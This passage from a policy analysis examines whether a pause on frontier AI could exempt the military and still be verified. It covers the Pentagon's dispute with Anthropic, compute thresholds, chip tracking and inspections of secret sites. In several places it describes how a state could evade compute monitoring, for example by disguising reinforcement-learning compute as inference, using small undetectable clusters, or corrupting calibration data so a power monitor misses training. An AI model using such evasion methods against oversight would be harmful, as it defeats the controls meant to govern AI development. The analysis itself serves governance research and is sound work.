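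The government owns computers that could train a large model. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Livermore, has about 44,500 AMD chips. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, which is optimistic for a machine built for physics simulations, they would pass 10²⁵ operations in about a week and match the training compute of Grok 4 in about 11 months. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced plans for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne, a civilian laboratory. On the same assumption, Solstice could match Grok 4's training compute in about two months.

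Building a frontier model takes more than chips. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for the nuclear weapons laboratories to use. Those laboratories got their best language model from a company even though they have excellent scientists and some of the world's fastest computers. Spy agencies that build their own software around commercial chatbots often fall far behind the latest public models, according to the Hindustan Times article, though an insider cited in it called the National Security Agency (NSA) a pocket of excellence.

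China's armed forces also use models from civilian developers, and they don't always need a contract to do so. In 2024, researchers at the army's Academy of Military Science and other institutes described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on an open-weight model from Meta. A year later, Reuters found a dozen army procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. By then, the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek.

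Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military, dated 2023 and 2024. Of the suppliers that won more than one contract, nearly three-quarters came from outside the traditional defence industry. A pause on Chinese companies would therefore slow the Chinese military too, but the military would keep the open models it already has and could still download new ones from any country that had not paused.

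### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 tested how far each side depended on the other. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted it for any lawful purpose. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. He also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger.

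Anthropic held out, and Hegseth chose the label. The company could afford to lose the Pentagon's business. It had just put its annual revenue rate at $14 billion, so losing even $200 million in a single year would have cut that by less than 1.5 per cent. The label put more revenue at risk because it also affected the Pentagon's contractors, many of which were Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin found in August that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one, but Lin's ruling remained in force.

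Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it refused work the contract allowed. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Pentagon may keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

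The Pentagon got what it wanted from the courts but could not quickly replace Claude. Trump gave it six months to phase Claude out, and Vincent later reported that the Pentagon expected to finish moving classified work in October. That was a long time to replace one supplier when several others were eager to step in. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) names OpenAI, Google and SpaceX among the companies that signed deals in May.

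### What a dependent military would do under a pause

A pause on companies' AI research would slow the armed forces' progress with AI, as its supporters expect, but probably not by much at first. The Pentagon is still learning to use the models it has, and a logistics officer who began using a chatbot this year could keep finding new uses for the same model for years.

The military's dependence on AI companies also gives the government a reason to undo the pause. The Pentagon treated two restrictions in one company's contract as a threat to national security, so it would probably not accept every company halting supply at once. With no competitors to turn to, it would have to exempt the companies, hire their staff or take them over.

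The cost would not prevent it. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, less than the combined ceiling of the four contracts from 2025 and a tiny part of a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion. Time would be a greater difficulty, because if switching between finished models takes most of a year, assembling a new training team from scratch would probably take longer. The quickest way to avoid that delay would be to take over a company's team intact.

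A companies-only pause that exempted defence work would also give the Pentagon more bargaining power over AI companies. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had plenty of other customers for its next model. Under such a pause, the Pentagon would be the only legal customer for new frontier models, and a company it blacklisted would have no frontier work. Companies that now insist on limits on military use would find those limits much harder to defend.

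So both inferences hold, but on different timescales. The pause would slow military AI development for perhaps a year or two, and during that time the government would have a growing incentive to rebuild the research it had stopped.

### Which activities a threshold would stop

"Military AI research" covers several activities that use very different amounts of compute. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it is trained on. Running the finished model takes about 2 × *N* operations per token. The table uses the Sanders-Casar bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

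| Activity | Typical compute | What would reveal a military purpose | Stopped at 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a frontier model | 10²⁶ or more | Often nothing | Yes |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | 10¹⁸ to 10²² | The training data | Only if the law also counts the original training |
| Running a model (inference) | Grows with use | The questions and documents | No |
| Running agents | Grows with use | The tasks and connected systems | No |
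| Training a target-recognition model | 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ | The images and the weapon | No |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. The model may not have a military purpose at this stage, because the developer hasn't yet decided on every use. A threshold works best here because it applies regardless of purpose.

Fine-tuning takes far less computation. ChatBIT's developers reportedly used a model with 13 billion parameters and about 100,000 military dialogues. If each dialogue had 500 tokens, one pass through them would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. A law that counted only new training would not cover this. Adding the base model's original training, as California's law does, would still leave ChatBIT below the threshold because its base model was small.

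Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour what worked. Most of the compute can go into generating the attempts, which looks just like ordinary use of the model. If a law counted only the compute used for the adjustments, a military laboratory could do a great deal of new training and report a small fraction of it.

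Any threshold on training would still allow inference, which uses substantial compute at military scale. Suppose 200,000 agents each produced a million tokens a day with a model that used 100 billion parameters per token. They would perform 4 × 10²² operations a day and pass 10²⁵ in about eight months. None of these operations would be training, though they could occupy chips that would otherwise train a banned model. Armed forces could also get better answers from an old model by running it for longer on each problem.

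Agents pose a further difficulty because they can do AI research. The same model can run an agent that drafts supply requests, which is harmless to a pause, or one that designs better training methods, which is the work the pause was meant to stop. To prevent the second use, Congress would have to regulate the task, for example by forbidding anyone to use recent models for AI research. An inspector would then have to know what agents were doing on classified networks.

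Target recognition is the easiest military AI activity to identify, but it is also the kind that a pause would leave alone. Training a standard image classifier takes a few times 10¹⁸ operations, which a single modern chip can do in a day. The classifier's purpose is usually clear from its training images and the drone that carries it.

### The cryptography findings

Codes protect both online banking and military secrets, so research into breaking them has always interested intelligence agencies. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the newest American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the government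 and were withholding their methods.

This was civilian research, done partly to learn what the models could do before their release. It was also obviously valuable to the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A bank could use the result to decide what to replace, and a spy could use it to decide what to attack. Vaynman and Volpe's measure of conversion speed hardly applies, because the NSA could use the result without converting it.

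The government responded with a small, selective pause. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to stop work in this area, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The government has therefore been willing to slow parts of AI development in private, although it says it opposes slowing AI.

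VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had stopped. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. Agence France-Presse, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the joint statement to mean that the two companies were still running tests. Both accounts could be true if the companies had stopped most of the research but kept small teams at work. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to do this, though it is a brief summary of another outlet's article. Americans who follow AI closely could not tell whether three well-known companies had paused one line of research, and a foreign government would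 have even less information.

A compute threshold would not have prevented the findings, because they came from using models the companies had already trained. A ban on new training would have left the NSA free to run those models on the same problems.

According to the Reuters report, the NSA is now considering permanent rules that would require security clearances for researchers doing sensitive cryptographic work, make companies limit their models' ability to find weaknesses, and give the NSA the first look at any significant discovery. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

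None of these reports mentions any limit on the NSA's own code-breaking. The proposed rules may be a sensible way to keep dangerous findings from criminals, but Chinese officials would probably assume that the NSA, which would see those findings first, would also be the first to use them.

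## Whether compliance could be verified around secret military sites

Most verification proposals start from hardware, because an inspector who can't tell what a model is for can still count the chips that trained it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into showing that declared chips did what their owners reported and showing that nobody is using undeclared ones. Inspectors would have to locate the chips, get owners to declare their data centres, check what the chips are doing and what researchers are working on, and search for undeclared sites. A military exemption weakens each step, because work paused elsewhere can lawfully continue at an exempt site where inspectors cannot see it.

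### How big a forbidden training run would be

A training run is easier to hide if it needs fewer chips. The number of chips is the run's total compute divided by what one chip can do in the time available:

*chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds)*

The Sanders-Casar bill and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, both use a limit of 10²⁵ operations. If an H100-class chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A run that reached the limit in that time would therefore need about 2,900 chips, which would have cost roughly $90 million at 2025 prices.

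*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 2,900 would draw just under 4. Many military bases could absorb that. The Department of Defense (2025) shortlisted 24 bases for small nuclear reactors and grouped them by the capacity that would meet their average demand, which was 5 to 10 megawatts for six bases and more than 40 for five. The run would add less than a tenth to demand at one of the largest bases, but at least a third at one of the smallest, which the electricity supplier would notice. Older Army figures in the American Nuclear Society's *Small Modular Reactors on Military Installations?* show a similar spread, with peak demand at 80 installations ranging from 0.6 to 132 megawatts.

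The limits in various proposals differ by a factor of a thousand, and the difficulty of hiding a breach differs with them.

| Training limit | Where it appears | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ | Sanders-Casar bill; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ | California's transparency law (a reporting line, not a ban) | 29,000 | 38 MW |
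| 10²⁷ | Two other proposals for international agreements | 290,000 | 380 MW |

A government could also use fewer chips by spreading the run over a longer period. About 800 chips drawing one megawatt could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year. Newer chips would need less power for the same work.

### Locating the chips and declaring the data centres

Chips are easier to monitor than buildings because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, write that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the fast memory these processors need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could log each new chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because better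 methods of distributed training will let many small sites train a model together.

The chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s, they could fill more than 300 clusters of the size in the example. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are, so inspectors would have to visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none were removed.

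Servers around the world might one day estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to their signals. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the responses, so this method needs better-protected chips than most of those in use.

Without a military exemption, the number of chips made should equal the number declared in the register plus the number scrapped, and a shortfall is evidence of cheating. An exemption adds a third category, chips delivered to the armed forces, which outsiders cannot audit. If 3,000 chips were then unaccounted for, they might be in a lawful missile-defence centre or in a company's data centre, running training that the pause forbids. The government could give the innocent explanation in either case.

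The US Army is about to make it harder to tell military data centres from commercial ones. In March 2026 it chose private investors to build very large data centres at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* reports that the developers will own and run them, pay the Army partly in computing capacity, and sell the surplus commercially. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) cites contracting documents for similar projects at Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that by late November the Army was inviting proposals for nine bases.

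A pause that applied only to companies would have to cover some of the chips in such a building and exempt others. A company owns the building, the Army owns the land, and each uses some of the chips. If the pause exempted the Army's share, the developer could move a paused project there by changing who had booked the chips. Fort Bliss is reportedly planned at three gigawatts, so a 4-megawatt run would use little more than a thousandth of its power.

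### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can check a declared data centre without understanding everything it does, using what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The owner logs the work of each chip, inspectors test the logs, and the owner then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days, so its owner could leave more than a quarter of them unexplained and still prove that no such run took place. At a site with 100,000 chips, the unexplained share over the same period has to stay below 3 per cent. Larger data centres therefore need much more accurate accounts, and exempting 3 per cent of the chip-hours at the larger site could hide the whole run.

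Inspectors could test the logs by rerunning a sample of the declared work on a computing cluster that both sides trust and checking whether the results match. They would need the owner's code and data, which a defence ministry would be very reluctant to give. Nobody has yet built such a cluster for two rival states.

Electrical measurements reveal less about the work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He fitted a statistical model only to permitted work (idling and running a finished language model) and used it to flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 short bursts of training hidden between permitted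 tasks, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

This is an impressive result for a method that needs no examples of cheating, but it comes from one chip and a 168-million-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. The operator also didn't adapt his disguises to the detector. If every chip in a 2,900-chip cluster had a monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would get more than 300 false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine signals from many chips before acting.

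The method's dependence on honest recordings is a bigger problem at a military site. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for almost all of the time the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. Deliberate corruption was harder to detect. Adding a minute and a half of training to about half an hour of calibration data made the monitor miss training that ran alongside permitted work. The monitor gave no sign of the failure, and it still caught training that was run openly, so a simple test would not have exposed the tampering. A ministry that recorded its own classified work with no inspector watching could therefore hide training from the monitor in this way.

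Limits on data transfer might suit secret sites better. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas using a model to answer questions does not. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, dividing a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and the equipment that limits the traffic, without seeing the code. A military user could still run most existing models. The limits wouldn't stop training that fits within one group, and better methods of distributed training could gradually make them less effective.

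*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) moves the check to the link between a whole cluster and the outside world. The method does not rely on a processor that both sides trust, which would remove one source of dispute between rival governments. Someone would still have to attach equipment to that link and keep the host from building a second link.

### Checking the research

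Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* catalogues 28 mechanisms for policing restrictions on AI research. Eight target covert projects, including whistleblowers, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve, such as resident auditors, code review and approval of research plans, apply to organisations that declare themselves. Five check declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

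Scher considers three kinds of violator, namely a secret state programme with very good security, an established developer that mostly obeys the law, and a rogue academic with few resources. A military laboratory under a selective pause would be a fourth. It could have the state programme's secrecy and the established developer's talent without breaking any law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A military exemption would make it too optimistic, because researchers could avoid the penalties by taking a government job.

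Research also needs far fewer chips than training. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, which an ordinary office can supply, and Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas were useful.

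The need to test new training methods at scale gives inspectors an opportunity. Suppose a hidden laboratory invents a better method on eight chips and wants to test it on 5,000. If all large clusters are under inspection, reviewers can look for unfamiliar methods in the training code, and the laboratory has nowhere to run the larger test without review. Scher considers this kind of review especially valuable. A military exemption would make it ineffective by leaving some large clusters where nobody reviews the code.

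Most of the other mechanisms for declared organisations would also work poorly at classified sites. Code review, monitoring of employees' computers and checks on what users ask a model all require reading the material that a defence ministry most wants to protect. Resident auditors with clearances could work at a secret site, but a rival's auditors wouldn't get clearances. Signed statements from several employees that no banned research is under way would reveal almost nothing secret, but Scher thinks a highly competent violator could easily defeat them.

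Scher concludes that unknown data centres are the hardest problem. A state could use them to run experiments and to run AI systems that generate research ideas and write the code to test them. For now, a secret programme needs both chips and scarce human experts. Once AI systems can do most of the research, it will need only the chips, and inspectors will no longer be able to detect it through its staff.

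### Searching for sites that nobody declared

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they need conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that, in its test, found every data centre above 10 megawatts (enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units on a 1,000-chip data centre look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip facility fits in a 12-metre container.

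The run in the example falls below that 10-megawatt line, as would a site with just under 10,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁶ operations in about ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 10-megawatt line comes from a single open study. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but nobody outside them knows by how much.

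Electricity records might reveal a site that can't be identified from overhead images, since AI chips often draw steady power day and night. But inspectors would need the utility's cooperation, and a base with its own generators may leave no such record. According to Cook, the Army wants power plants alongside its new data centres and will reject bids for data centres alone. The Department of Defense is also considering small reactors that could supply a base independently of the grid. The reactors are meant to keep bases running through blackouts, but Scher and Thiergart identify military reactors as a possible source of covert power.

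Under a selective pause, finding a military data centre might not show whether the government was complying. A satellite could detect a 50-megawatt data centre on an air base, but it could not show whether the chips inside were scheduling aircraft maintenance or training a frontier model, and both uses would be lawful.

### What inspections give away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments often refuse to open their military sites even when they intend to keep their promises. An inspector who can confirm that a base contains no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

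Their model has one state that might arm secretly and a rival that might monitor it. If future gains count as much as present ones, the first state will not cheat secretly as long as:

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k*

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before the rival can respond, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which makes it the most the rival can offer as a reward. *G* is the gain from arming successfully, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

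Suppose *S* is 10, *k* is 2 and λ is 20 per cent. If successful cheating is worth 30, inspectors need at least a 25 per cent chance of detecting it to deter it. If it is worth 50, they need at least a 75 per cent chance. If any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating would reveal so much that the rival would prefer to use the information to attack, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing enough to endanger the host.

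AI could easily resemble the second case, because a government that thinks superintelligence will win wars will expect a huge gain from cheating. But Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring revealed only whether a government was complying, some deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat. So it matters greatly whether engineers can verify compliance without revealing anything else about the site.

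Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 invasion. Likewise, a defence ministry that refused to open a data centre might be hiding a forbidden training run, or it might only be protecting its war plans.

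The trade-off is worst for highly integrated technologies such as AI. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that an inspector who checked training runs could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and where the bottlenecks are. A military exemption is attractive because it keeps inspectors away from the sites where they could do the most harm, but rivals most want to check those same sites.

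Better sensors don't necessarily make compliance easier to verify, because technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, as Jane Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). Daley thinks AI makes this problem worse, because a future system could work out a laboratory's schedule by combining years of harmless-looking compliance reports with satellite images and hiring records. A host that fears this will release less data. The remaining uncertainty gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more inspections, which makes the host more afraid.

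### Inspecting without learning the secrets

Managed access, the oldest answer to this problem, lets the host admit inspectors but control what they see. If the host refuses one kind of access, it has to offer another way to settle the question. At a military data centre, the host might first state how many chips the building holds and how many are training models. Staff would remove papers and cover screens and labels. The inspectors would then choose racks at random, check serial numbers and seals, and attach their instruments. The instruments would stay in the building, and the inspectors would take away only an agreed result, such as "consistent with the declaration".

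Inspectors could probably detect forbidden training by testing a small random sample of a site's chips. If 2,900 of 100,000 chips were running it, testing about 100 would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At a site the size of Fort Bliss, which could power over two million H100s, they would need to test about 2,400 for the same chance of detecting the same number of forbidden chips. Because the host could stop the run before inspectors reached the racks, they would also need instruments that keep recording between visits. The host must also be unable to exempt racks it wants to hide.

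Physicists have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads. In template verification, a machine compares a warhead with a "golden copy" that both sides already accept as genuine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a version in which the inspector sees only two kinds of neutron count, because the full spectrum could reveal the design. The AI equivalent would be a device that reports only whether a cluster has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train one model. Both methods depend on a trustworthy starting point. A false golden copy would undermine the warhead test much as a corrupted recording undermines Kimpson's monitor.

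The devices for such a check are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility and finds that those most needed for treaties, including on-chip meters and proofs of what a training run did, are still in research and development. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor that could be added to existing chips in less than two years. The 2026 paper still lists verification with such processors among the techniques that need more research.

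A pause that applied only to companies would be hard to verify even with perfect metering devices, because a meter can prove how many operations a chip performed but not that the work was for national defence.

Intelligence agencies can search without the host's permission, so classification hinders their methods less than any others. They could intercept messages, follow chip purchases and recruit people inside a programme. But Coe and Vaynman note that disclosing evidence of cheating can make later cheating harder to detect, for instance by exposing a source. So a government might know that its rival had broken the pause but be unable to convince anyone else. The American public would have a further problem, because the agencies best able to find a secret project at home would be among those the pause exempted.

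Relying on whistleblowers costs little and needs no new technology. Scher suggests copying the American scheme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and offering asylum to informants' families. If each person in a secret programme had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a programme with 200 staff would have an 87 per cent chance of being exposed that year, and one with 20 staff would have an 18 per cent chance. Governments choose loyal people for secret work, so the true figures may be much lower, and they will fall further as AI systems replace researchers.

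The table gives the state of each technique at the end of 2026.

| Technique | Use at a classified site | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and filming chips | Works if the host admits inspectors, but reveals the site's computing power | Usable now |
| Location checks on chips | Could reveal only a rough location | Needs more secure chips |
| Limits on data transfer between chips | Works without access to code | Needs minor changes to existing equipment, and testing against cheats |
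| Power signatures | Needs honest recordings of permitted work | Laboratory test on one chip |
| Network taps and fingerprints | Could keep the content hidden | Research stage |
| On-chip meters and proofs of training | Could release only a yes or no | Research stage |
| Rerunning declared work | Exposes code and data unless both sides trust the computers | No trusted clusters yet |
| Automated code review | Reads what the host wants to hide | Tools exist, but inspectors can't yet be sure that every project passes through them |
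| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible, but secrecy laws deter people | Usable now |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Works without permission | Usable now; satellites are reliable above about 10 MW |

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about combining techniques. They describe six largely independent layers, all of which a cheat would have to defeat: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think states could eventually become confident in such a system, though cheats could probably get round the three hardware layers unless much more research is done on them. They designed the system for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so the run in the example is near the smallest it could be expected to catch. None of the hardware layers would operate at an exempt site, and staff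 there could be forbidden to talk, which would leave only national intelligence.

### What an inspector would have to prove

| Design | What the inspector has to prove | What an undeclared military cluster would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Companies-only pause | Companies have stopped, and work at exempt sites really belongs to the state | Nothing, because it is lawful |
| Threshold pause | No site, civilian or military, has trained a model above the limit | A possible breach if it is large enough to pass the limit |
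| Comprehensive pause | No site has passed the limit, and nobody is doing banned research | A breach if it exceeds 16 H100s, under the draft by Scher and colleagues |

A pause that covers only companies needs the fewest inspections. A government could probably verify most of it at home with auditors, chip counts and power meters, but Chinese officials would learn nothing from the results about the Army's share of Fort Bliss.

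A comprehensive pause gives inspectors the clearest rule about hardware, since any sizeable hidden cluster is a breach whatever it is used for. The pause's ban on research is the hardest part to verify, because the first experiments may need only eight chips.

If a pause banned only training runs above a compute threshold, inspectors would not have to judge what a run was for, and they could skip most of the search for small experiments. They would still have to enter military data centres, but checking whether a run exceeded the limit is a narrow enough task for managed access and, eventually, for sealed meters. How well this worked would depend heavily on where governments set the limit. At 10²⁵ operations, a state could break it with a cluster that satellites would probably miss. At 10²⁷, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach the limit. But 10²⁷ is twice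 the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so that limit would still allow governments to conduct larger training runs than Grok 4's.

A high limit would also become less useful each year. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, governments would have to cut the limit tenfold roughly every two years to hold capability steady. A limit that began at 10²⁷ would fall to 10²⁵ within about four years, and a developer could exceed it with only 2,900 chips. Inspectors would have to get much better at finding small sites during the pause, or governments would have to restrict the research that reduces the compute needed for training, including research in their own military laboratories.

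## Whether a rival could answer a secret advance in time

Detecting a forbidden training run helps only if the other country still has time to respond. This response window must be long enough to notice the breach and act on it before the cheating country catches up or pulls ahead. Diplomats have designed an agreement on uranium around such a window.

### Breakout time in the Iran deal

In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (the JCPOA), breakout time meant how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, roughly 25 kilograms. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* explains that this did not include the time needed to build the weapon. American negotiators had instructions to raise breakout time from a few months to a year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

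Breakout time depended on how much enriched uranium Iran had, how enriched it was, and the number and efficiency of Iran's centrifuges. The deal limited all four. Iran could keep 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent and enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges. It had previously held 12,000 kilograms, some enriched to nearly 20 per cent, and 19,000 centrifuges. JINSA (2022), a think tank that criticised the deal, warned that a breakout time below two months might be too short to detect a rush to build a bomb and respond.

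The one-year estimate depended on judgements about how Iran would cheat. Iran could keep about 14,000 spare centrifuges, and one critic called it "laughable" to suppose that Iran would leave them in storage. Brookings replied that the estimate already allowed for the considerable time needed to install them. The Washington Institute worried about a "sneak-out" using a hidden plant, and about research into better centrifuges. The limits would also expire one by one, and the Bipartisan Policy Center calculated that breakout time would fall to three weeks within 16 years.

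The deal collapsed long before then. The United States withdrew in 2018, and in July 2019 Iran began exceeding the uranium limit in response, according to JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019). By December 2020 breakout time had fallen to three or four months. A year's warning had protected the other governments against a sudden dash for a bomb by Iran, but not against one of them leaving the deal.

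A proposal that circulated before the Trump-Xi summit in September 2026 would design an AI pause in the same way. Governments would freeze AI at a level from which even a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, such as fully automated AI research. The target is longer than the one year used for Iran because AI progress is harder to predict. The last stage before dangerous capabilities may go fastest, since a better model can help build its successor, while enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich more.

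The proposal's author thinks fully automated research is only one or two years away at the current pace, and would therefore have companies delete GPT-6 and Anthropic's best models of the time. Deletion would add only about six to eight months, because anyone can keep a copy of the best open-weight models, which the author puts that far behind. The breakout time would then be roughly 18 to 32 months, so governments would probably have to limit chips as well.

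### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the response window for AI with a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after *T\** months:

*T\* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δ × G ÷ a*

Here *G* is the gap in capability when the leader halts, δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio *u* therefore compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

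If *u* is 3.9 and δ is 0.132, a follower that was six months behind before the halt needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the original lag because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, and copying had supplied about 80 per cent of its progress.

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them. Both figures are close to ChinaTalk's estimates for China, but the catch-up time depends heavily on the rival. In the model, a rival six months behind with as much compute as the leader and no need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months.

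The window also shrinks while both countries obey the rules. Gan assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months, since a pause on research need not stop anyone from buying chips to serve customers. A country that starts cheating in the second year therefore has the same AI models as when the pause began, but more chips. In Gan's full model, where AI also speeds up research, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

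### How much monitoring would deter cheating

A secret advance pays off only if nobody discovers it within the window. If monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average, the chance of discovery within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). To deter cheating, Gan requires:

*m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(B − R) ÷ (C − R)]*

Gan sets a country's payoff at 2.5 if both countries cooperate (*C*), 3.2 if it succeeds in a breakout (*B*) and 1.0 in an open race (*R*). These values make ξ, the temptation to cheat, 0.383. With a 12-month window, monitoring has to produce 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months.

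That gives only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, but it is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. A country that cheats has a 68 per cent chance of a payoff of 3.2 and a 32 per cent chance of 1.0, for an average of about 2.5, the same as it would get by cooperating.

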